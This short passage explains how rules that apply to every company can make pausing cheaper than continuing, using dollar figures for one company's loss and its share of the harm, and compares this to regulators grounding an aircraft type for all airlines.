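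Rules that apply to every company can make pausing the cheaper choice. If the company's rivals had to pause for the same reason, its loss from pausing might fall from $50 million to $10 million, which is less than its $20 million share of the harm. Similarly, when a regulator grounds a type of aircraft, it does so for every airline in the country, so none can win passengers by continuing to fly it.
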